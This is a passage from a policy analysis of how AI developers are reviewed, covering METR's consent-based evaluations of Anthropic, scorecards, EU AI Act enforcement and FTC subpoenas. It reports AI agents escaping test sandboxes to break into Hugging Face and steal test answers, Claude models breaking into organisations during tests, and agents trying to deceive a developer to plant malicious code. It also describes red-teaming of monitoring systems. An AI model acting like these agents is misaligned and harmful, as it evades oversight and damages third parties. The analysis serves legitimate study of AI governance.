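- **The same finding keeps coming back.** The reviewer closes it, reopens it or extends its deadline, and the consequences never get more serious.
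- **Ratings rise but independent measures don't.** An AI developer's safety scores might improve every year while outside testers keep finding the same weaknesses.
- **One person accepts a report and also closes it.** Nobody else checks that the repair happened.
- **The reviewed organisation chooses the evidence.** It picks the records, the staff to interview or the version of the model to test.
- **The reviewer has something to lose from bad news.** It sells the organisation advice, needs another invitation, or reports the number of organisations it has improved as its own success.
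- **People who raise problems lose their assignments.** Those who let the problems continue keep theirs.
- **An independent check disappears.** Its replacement measures how well the reviewer follows procedure, and no longer what the reviewer misses.

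## What evaluators admitted by consent have been able to report

English councils could choose whether to invite peer reviewers, and AI developers have much the same choice about METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR can't demand documents or fine anyone. Government testing institutes also work mainly by agreement. Organizations that publish scorecards can grade a developer without its consent, but they have no right to inspect the company.

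### What each side gets

The evaluator sees information it couldn't otherwise obtain, and the developer gets an opinion that outsiders are more likely to believe than its own. In return for access, the evaluator keeps the developer's secrets and usually lets the developer remove passages before publication. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions.

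Evaluators and developers have argued over how much control developers should keep over what is published. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

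The companies reasonably feared that evaluators working in their offices might take secrets to a rival. METR's *Updates* record two security incidents at METR in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

On 15 October Anthropic announced more generous terms for METR. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can question these redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

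Newer evaluators get less access and freedom. Those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom afterwards. An evaluator that hopes to move up a tier has a reason to be lenient with the company that decides. Gujarat's auditors had a similar reason when they wanted the same plant to hire them again the next year.

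METR is better protected against this pressure because it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work. But METR acknowledges that developers give it access and free use of their models. If a developer withdrew that access, METR would keep its income but could no longer review that company. METR may also be unable to keep developers' secrets from the FTC, which plans to question it.

### A criticism that changed the report

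Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the February 2026 report, it argued that there was very little risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

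METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. In May, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that took the expected changes into account, with an appendix on the differences. So a reviewer with no power to penalise got a developer to correct its report, and readers could see what the reviewer had thought before the correction. However, the correction was to Anthropic's argument that the risk was low, which Anthropic could improve without reducing the risk itself.

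METR has also helped developers test how they monitor their own AI agents. In March one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. Developers have an interest in fixing such flaws, so consent may work best for this kind of review.

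### Two reviews in the autumn of 2026

METR's next two reviews of Anthropic concerned the risk report of August 2026. Nikola Jurkovic, Tim Hua and Beth Barnes of METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. A second team, working under very different terms, measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

| | October review of misalignment | November assessment of acceleration |
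|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal version of the risk report | The internal report, scores of unreleased models, data on training and spending, staff surveys and about 15 interviews |
| Effort | Fairly light | About 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October |
| Anthropic's power over the text | Could redact any part or veto publication | Could redact anything non-public |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

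In the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right about why the risk was low, that reason for reassurance won't last as the models improve.

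They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic's comments before publication led to some small wording changes and an improvement in method, but Jurkovic and colleagues did not change any conclusion.

The November assessment had a bigger finding but also a much bigger gap in the evidence. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the rate were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier one. It thought AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Scores on Anthropic's internal index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR was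 confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this.

Much of what evaluators reported depended on models the public has never used. The internal models' scores make it hard to argue that there was one jump and otherwise no change of pace. Someone looking only at released models could still argue this, as the blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three internal models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Staff using the best of them said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. The figure comes from interviews and informal polls, so it is weak evidence of the true effect, but outsiders hadn't known that staff were reporting anything like it.

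Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind these conclusions, including METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration down. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

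The second reason is a good one, because a detailed account of why Anthropic's research had sped up would be useful to any rival. But it also means that outsiders are least likely to see the evidence most relevant to the risk. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to say which of them depended on redacted material. It warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, according to the German version of its report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and METR's researchers disagreed about some of it.

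Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, had raised the underlying problem in September. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argued that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. An accountant can certify figures the public never sees because accountants agree on how to add them up. But there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so two competent evaluators could read the same hidden files and reach different conclusions.

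### Had Anthropic understated the acceleration?

In its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR also compared its own findings with the report and thought that it understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

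The two estimates are closer than they look because they measure different things. Anthropic described how much AI sped up its research in the summer, while METR's doubling was the total increase in pace by October, from all causes. If AI accounted for 60% of a doubling, it would have raised the pace to 1.6 times its earlier level, which is compatible with Anthropic's statement. METR therefore needs more evidence than the doubling to dispute the report. It did find that the interviews and surveys were consistent with AI causing a full doubling, but readers can't see most of its other evidence.

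On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. This was a partial concession at most, and METR may not have caused it, since McCandlish had already promised that the company would publish its own analysis. Anthropic also set the threshold itself. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to its safety policy, so the company had recently revised the standard METR was checking it against.

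### What Anthropic found while preparing for METR

A planned review can also make a developer search its own records again. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests before disclosing in July that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during such tests. The search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic noticed in August while collecting material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

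Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this review found the same four serious incidents and no others. METR hadn't accused anyone and had no penalty to threaten. Anthropic had already disclosed the first three incidents, so admitting a fourth would probably do it little further harm, while being caught with an undisclosed one would have been embarrassing.

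This is one case, and Anthropic is the source for it. Still, it resembles what happened under the EPA's Audit Policy, when facilities that expected closer scrutiny disclosed more.

### Government institutes that test by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for several developers. They give each developer detailed findings that it can act on, and publish less than they share. Their published work includes joint evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 from late 2024. The fullest account of how a problem was fixed, however, came from a developer.

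In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of receiving the report. The UK institute had also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to engineering fixes.

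In the case of ChatGPT Agent, supportive review worked about as well as it could. The reviewer had skills the developer lacked, the developer wanted the flaw fixed, and nobody had to argue about blame. But the public heard about the flaw after it was fixed, from the developer, which the story made look good. A developer that ignored a report would have no reason to publicise it, so cases like this can't show how often developers act on what the institutes tell them.

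The UK institute has also published bad news. It reported unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic said it planned to assess those transcripts too. The institute was in a stronger position to report this than METR was in November because it had evidence from its own tests, whereas an evaluator that examines a company's internal records has to ask the company what it may repeat.

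### Scorecards, which need no invitation

A scorecard can embarrass a company that refuses to cooperate. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about things like training data and computing power. For the 2024 edition, they asked 19 developers to submit reports, and 14 did. Those 14 averaged 58 points, compared with 37 for the companies in the first edition seven months earlier. On average, each disclosed previously unpublished information on about 17 indicators.

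Answering therefore raised companies' scores, but partly because the index gives points for answers. The figures are good evidence that a public score can bring out information, but little evidence about whether the companies that answered were safer. The average fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because that edition had some new criteria and new companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The large frontier developers mostly scored in the middle. The researchers suggested that these companies avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little incentive to aim for a high one.

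Expert reviewers grade companies on safety as well as disclosure for the Future of Life Institute's index. Forkast reports 2026 grades that appear to come from this index. For "existential safety", which covers controls against catastrophic harm, no company scored higher than C-. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received F. When every company does badly, customers who care about safety have no much better alternative, so a bad grade probably harms each company less.

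Scorecards also depend on what companies choose to publish or submit. An index that rewards developers for publishing a risk report would have credited Anthropic for its August report whether or not the report understated the acceleration. Raising that question required access to the internal data.

### Who decides what the public sees

With Anthropic's consent, METR obtained evidence that no regulator is known to have held at the time. When METR began its assessment in August, the EU AI Office had only just gained the power to fine developers and had not yet sent its first formal requests for information. METR got scores for unreleased models and time with two researchers it considered Anthropic's best informed on the subject. A regulator can demand documents, but it would struggle to compel that sort of help. METR also published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic while the company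 was preparing to go public.

However, developers have used their control for more than protecting secrets. RBC-Ukraine, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI removed non-public data from the final report on the Hugging Face incident and also changed its structure, tone and emphasis. The researchers said that the main conclusions remained. That is reassuring, but changing tone and emphasis doesn't protect trade secrets, and it affects what a busy reader takes away.

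Other redactions have been minor. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI removed details of a checklist of assurances, some long extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato, a METR staff member, said that none of these removals affected the conclusions or the tone, and that METR had not intended the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR also thought in 2025 that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game a review.

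Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but didn't, which counts in its favour. This is weaker evidence about vetoes in general, because the public may never hear of a review that a developer blocks. Suppose evaluators finish ten reviews and developers block the two most damaging. Readers would see eight reviews, each truthfully stating that the developer changed no conclusions, and the system would look more open than it is.

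Openness can also put a company at a disadvantage. Anthropic was named in the headlines about runaway acceleration because it had let METR measure the acceleration. A rival that was moving just as fast but had refused such access would not have been named. Readers who conclude that Anthropic is the most dangerous developer may be assuming that the organisation that discloses the most has the most problems, a mistake that Edmondson's hospital data illustrate.

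Evaluators could partly address this by announcing each review when it starts, along with its scope, their right to publish and a date for the result. If a review were then blocked, readers would see that its result was missing. At present, even the existence of a review can be secret. METR (2026) limits its most sensitive information, including which developer's unreleased model it is testing, to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames. Some of that secrecy protects a product launch, but an evaluator could still publish the announcement once the model was released.

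## How governments moved from cooperation towards compulsion in 2025 and 2026

METR sees only what developers agree to show it. During 2025 and 2026, governments gained powers to demand more. The European Union phased in its powers according to a plan, with a year of help before any penalties. The United States had no such plan. States passed laws requiring incident reports, the White House negotiated voluntary pledges, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began demanding documents. The effect of either approach on reporting is hard to isolate, because a run of serious AI incidents in the summer of 2026 gave companies much more to report just as the rules were changing.

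### The cooperative year in Brussels

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't investigate or fine anyone for breaching them until 2 August 2026. EUbusiness reported that the Commission promised its AI Office would work closely with companies during that year to help them comply, especially those that had signed the Code of Practice.

The Office spent the year receiving information from the developers of the most advanced models and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they assessed and reduced risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues its first tool of choice. It adds that they would continue and perhaps intensify from August 2026, with formal powers available where talking wasn't enough. This approach is close to the enforcement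 pyramid, with the upper levels added on a fixed date.

Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, saw the supervision from the companies' side and calls it "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers' representatives are good witnesses to how an office behaves, but we can learn little from this about how frank their clients were.

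The year was not a test of supportive review by itself, for two reasons. Developers knew when fines would become possible, so a developer deciding what to admit in spring 2026 was already thinking about possible fines that autumn. The Commission also used the dialogues both to support companies and to assess their compliance, and the same Office would later handle enforcement. Without a firewall between these roles, a cautious lawyer would have advised a client to discuss its plans freely but say little about its past failures. It is unknown whether companies took that advice.

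### The first formal requests

The Office sent its first formal requests for information about three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler dates them to 24 August, as does Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*. A law firm's article on Mondaq gives 29 August, which is too late, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the AI Act. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) dates that post to the last weekend of August and the Commission's public confirmation to 1 September.

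More than 30 companies received requests. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko* reports that Virkkunen later described two groups. About ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese developers, had to answer questions about safety. About twenty others had to explain how they handled copyright and what data they had used for training.

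The second group of companies had stayed out of the cooperative year. According to the article on Mondaq, they had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal dialogues with the Office. The Office therefore went straight to a formal demand. This resembles tit for tat, although some of the companies may have stayed away because they didn't realise the rules applied to them.

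OpenAI and Anthropic had both cooperated by signing the Code of Practice, but both still received formal safety requests. The requests were legal demands, though the Office enclosed guidance on how outside experts should evaluate a model. Any benefit from cooperating may appear only when the Commission sets a fine, because Article 101 of the Act requires it to take account of commitments made under a code of practice.

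The maximum fine for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer is the same as for breaching the safety duties (3% of worldwide turnover for a large company), so a company can't lower its maximum fine by lying about a shortfall. Before fining a company, the European Commission must give it preliminary findings and at least 21 days to reply. The Commission's rules of procedure also let it reopen a closed case that relied on misleading information. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings.

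The Office also invited insiders to report violations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists a secure whistleblower tool among the instruments supporting enforcement and promises to treat reports confidentially. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter* had covered the tool's launch by 1 December 2025. For about eight months, the Office could receive tips about general-purpose models but had no power to investigate them formally or impose fines, which it gained in August 2026.

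### An incident that fell between the laws

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said the attack had come from agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safety filters turned off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

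California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which the three laws define identically. But Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that this definition may not cover what happened.

Three of its four categories require actual harm, with thresholds ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the losses were limited.

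That leaves a category for models that deceive their developer, which has several conditions that must all be met:

- **Deception.** The model must use deceptive techniques against the developer to get round its controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents evaded restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but they may simply have used every means available without trying to hide anything.
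- **Outside a test for that behaviour.** The deception mustn't come from an evaluation designed to elicit it. This condition is arguably met, because OpenAI was testing cyber skills and hadn't planned for an attack on a real company.
- **Greater risk of catastrophe.** The incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to satisfy, since the actual damage was far from the mass casualties the laws have in mind.

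A developer would often have to investigate an incident thoroughly to know whether the law required a report, even though reporting is meant to start such an investigation. The developer is also the first to judge whether a report is required, and it has a clear interest in the answer.

California would have learned little even from a mandatory report. Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require little more than the date and a short summary, which would leave out how the agents escaped and whether there were earlier warning signs. California's penalties are also small. New York's law could not have applied in July, regardless of its definition, because it wasn't yet in force.

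California might also be able to use SB 53's fines for breaking a published safety framework. If a company's framework promised a secure test environment, an escape could be evidence that the company broke the framework, even if it didn't count as a critical safety incident. But this would work only if the company had made that specific promise.

### What companies disclosed, and how late

OpenAI therefore probably told the public more than state law required. But it did so after the victim had gone public, so its statement is weak evidence of what a developer does when nobody else has noticed a problem.

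Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July is better evidence, because the company found those three break-ins by searching its own test records. It didn't notice the fourth, which happened in January, until about seven months later. The Hugging Face incident had probably made every developer wonder about its own logs. The disclosure also came three days before the Commission's fining powers began, but two disclosures in one month are too few to tell whether that mattered.

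The UK AI Security Institute provides a rough comparison for reporting speed. According to Wright, agents it was testing took 19 unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July, across 10 of 122 test runs. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a real software project by deceiving its developer. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of its security team noticing it, and published a report on 4 August, a week after the last action. The institute had less to lose than a company would, since it sells no models and most of the bad behaviour came from other developers' models, but a week is evidently long enough to produce a useful first account.

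A company can be slow to notice an incident or slow to tell anyone about it. Anthropic's seven-month delay was mainly in noticing. A stricter reporting deadline would not have shortened it, because SB 53's 15 days start only when the developer discovers the incident. Better monitoring would have helped, as would a duty to search old records after a similar failure elsewhere.

In November, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that companies had sent incident reports to the Commission, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), this was partly because companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

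### From voluntary documents to a possible prosecution

The EU moved up the pyramid fairly quickly in handling these incidents. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described by Constantin (2026) in *AI must remain under human direction*. On 6 November it sent further questions, asking the two companies how many incidents there had been, which of them had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

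In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

This sequence suggests that voluntary cooperation gave the Office less information than it wanted, but it doesn't show that compulsion gave it more. The companies answered the formal requests, but the Office then needed another round of questions, and outsiders can't compare the documents from each stage. The companies may have held things back at first, or they may equally have sent everything they had and kept searching.

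It is also unclear whether the Act applies. It generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and some lawyers think this covers both companies' incidents. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing but do if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

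The Commission's broad reading is attractive because developers often test their most capable models before anyone else can use them, and with some safeguards off. But it could also make honest reporting riskier for developers. In July, a developer that thought test incidents were exempt could describe one publicly without admitting to any violation of the AI Act. If the Commission's view prevails, the same description would become evidence against the developer.

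### A pact and an investigation

The US federal government offered cooperation and began an investigation at almost the same time. On 29 September the White House announced the accord in which six AI companies agreed to hire outside auditors, now due by 31 December.

The next day, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. Two weeks later it sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands for documents. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, citing Axios, reported that the FTC wanted material on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and planned to send demands to third-party organisations later.

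The federal government pursued cooperation and compulsion at the same time. It asked companies to let auditors look for weaknesses in their controls while another agency was collecting evidence of such weaknesses. A company's lawyers would be negligent to treat the two as separate matters.

### Did honesty cost the companies anything?

One can easily argue that governments punished candour. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly explained their incidents, and they are the companies that now face subpoenas by name and, reportedly, formal EU proceedings. Yet Virkkunen has also mentioned losses of control at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators, according to Punto Informatico. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that as long as reporting stayed voluntary, forthcoming companies would attract more scrutiny than uncooperative ones.

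Virkkunen also said that a company shouldn't put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. That is a sensible rule for products, but a developer writing its next risk report may conclude that it should avoid the word "dangerous".

OpenAI would probably have faced questions even if it had not come forward, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in. Regulators were more plausibly responding to the attack than to the confession. In Europe, about twenty companies received formal requests partly because they had published too little, so staying silent also carried a risk. Nobody has yet fined OpenAI or Anthropic over these incidents, but the inquiries take up their lawyers' time and bring bad publicity, which may be what other companies notice.

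The timing of the FTC's inquiry could be the best evidence against the claim that candour brought it on. If the agency began before OpenAI's statement of 21 July, the statement can't have caused the inquiry. But CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* says only that the agency opened it "this summer", which could mean before or after the statement. Even an inquiry that began in June could have changed direction after the disclosures, and by October the FTC was asking specifically about safety incidents. An earlier start would therefore weaken the claim without showing that candour did developers no harm.

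Anthropic's case is the more important one to watch because the company searched its own records and reported what it found, whereas OpenAI's situation involved both disclosure by the company and exposure by the victim. If the Commission treats the two companies alike, other developers may conclude that searching old transcripts mostly produces evidence for a regulator. They would have reason to start searching if the Commission closed Anthropic's case early or said publicly that coming forward reduced a penalty. The Commission may have good reasons unrelated to candour for treating the two differently, such as how much damage each incident did, so it would need to explain which reasons it relied on.

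### What a subpoena does to an evaluator's promise

The FTC's plan to question METR tests whether a contract alone can keep what a reviewer learns from reaching a regulator. METR holds notes from interviews with Anthropic's staff, figures on unreleased models and the evidence Anthropic redacted before publication. Those staff spoke to a nonprofit that couldn't penalise their employer. If their answers reach an agency that can, the next people METR interviews may bring a lawyer or decline to talk.

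The damage might be limited, because the FTC can demand most of the underlying documents from Anthropic directly. METR's files add the interview notes and its private judgements, including disagreements among its researchers. A company would find this evidence the hardest to explain away.

METR could protect its sources by keeping fewer records. NASA's analysts return the strip with a pilot's name on it, so they have no name to hand over if somebody later asks. Six METR employees already work on Anthropic's hardware and could leave their notes there, but the FTC could still demand the notes from Anthropic and question the employees about what they remember. Without records, METR also couldn't defend its conclusions when a developer disputes them. That would be a serious loss, since METR already asks readers to trust findings whose evidence they can't see.

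It would be better if the FTC said in advance what it will not use, as the FAA does with pilots' reports. It could, for example, promise not to seek interview notes from independent evaluators unless it suspected a crime or deliberate deception. Congress could make that promise binding. Without that promise, evaluators should tell interviewees that confidentiality has limits.

### The actual penalties in the reporting rule

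The reporting rule compares the net loss from reporting a shortfall with the expected penalty for hiding it, and the result varies widely across the actual maximum penalties.

Suppose reporting an incident costs a developer $6 million, net of any help it receives and not counting fines. California's maximum fine for one violation is less than that, so it wouldn't offset the cost of reporting even if discovery were certain. For a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, so a 1% chance of discovery would be enough to offset it.

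That comparison assumes that the EU wouldn't fine a company for what it admits. Nothing guarantees this. Article 101 tells the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of a breach, along with the company's commitments, but it promises no discount for self-reports. Let *q* be the chance that an admitted incident ends in a maximum fine, and *p* the chance that a hidden one does. A developer whose net cost of reporting, apart from fines, is *c* will report if

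*c* + *qF* < *pF*, which is the same as *c* < (*p* − *q*)*F*

The table uses invented probabilities, with *p* at 10%.

| Regime | Maximum fine (*F*) | Chance of that fine after admitting (*q*) | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1m | 0% | $6m | $0.1m | Hide |
| EU | $600m | 0% | $6m | $60m | Report |
| EU | $600m | 5% | $36m | $60m | Report |
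| EU | $600m | 12% | $78m | $60m | Hide |

The break-even value of *q* is 9%. When admitting an incident is more likely to lead to a fine than hiding it, raising the maximum fine gives developers more reason to hide it. For example, doubling the fine in the last row would increase the advantage of hiding from $18 million to $30 million.

This is plausible, because an admission gives a regulator most of its evidence, and a small office with many companies to watch will begin with the cases it already knows about. But the calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because a company that hides an incident from the Commission may commit a second violation by failing to report it. The Commission could strengthen the incentive to report by announcing how much it will reduce fines for companies that come forward. The EPA did this under its Audit Policy, although companies had no enforceable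 right to the reduction.

Raising *p* would also help, without burdening companies that report. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society and other groups point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. According to Uuk, they ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including evaluation results and the use of computing power.

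### Can auditors hired by developers speak freely?

An auditor hired under the White House accord may well be frank with the board committee that receives its report. Directors have reason to want the truth about a control that doesn't work, and a private finding doesn't damage the company's reputation. But nobody else learns what the auditor found or whether the company fixed the problem.

Like Gujarat's auditors before the reform, an auditor who expects the contract to be renewed has a reason to soften bad news, perhaps by describing a failure as an opportunity for improvement. The FTC's inquiry is another reason for caution, because a finding that safeguards don't work could become evidence that a company misled its customers. The company's lawyers will therefore probably want to see drafts.

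The EU has stricter rules for the experts it appoints to evaluate models. The European Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but an audit firm that accepts work under the accord may find it harder to work for the Commission the following year. Few firms have the skills for either job, so developers could end up hiring most of the people who might otherwise have checked them.

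The accord's auditors would be freer if they could report a problem to someone outside the company when it wasn't fixed within a set period. The companies could also publish the auditor's opinion in full, including any disagreement. Neither change would require a penalty, but a company would have to accept both before the audit began, without knowing what the auditor would find.

### How to tell whether disclosure has changed

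Four dates for each incident would help show whether developers became more candid after 2 August 2026: when it happened, when the developer noticed it, when the developer told a regulator and when the public heard. If developers became more candid, they should take less time to tell a regulator after noticing an incident. If they only monitored their models better, that delay should stay the same, but they should notice incidents sooner. The change in the number of reported incidents would be a poor measure, because developers are running more agents and have started looking harder for trouble.

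Regulators would also need a list of incidents from sources other than the developers, such as victims, whistleblowers, journalists and outside testers. Regulators would then check how many of those incidents the developers had reported before anyone else raised them. Suppose outsiders found ten incidents in the year before the Commission's powers began, and developers had already reported four of them. If outsiders found ten more the following year and developers had already reported eight, that would be good evidence of greater disclosure, even if the total number of reports had fallen.

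The measure has a flaw, since outsiders mostly notice incidents that cause damage, and developers may be more willing to report those because they expect to be caught. The regulator should therefore also pick some tests at random and search the original logs. The answers to the Commission's November questions could provide a starting point if the Commission published totals in the same categories for every developer, including those that have disclosed nothing. With about ten companies and perhaps a few dozen incidents, only a large change could be confidently distinguished from chance.
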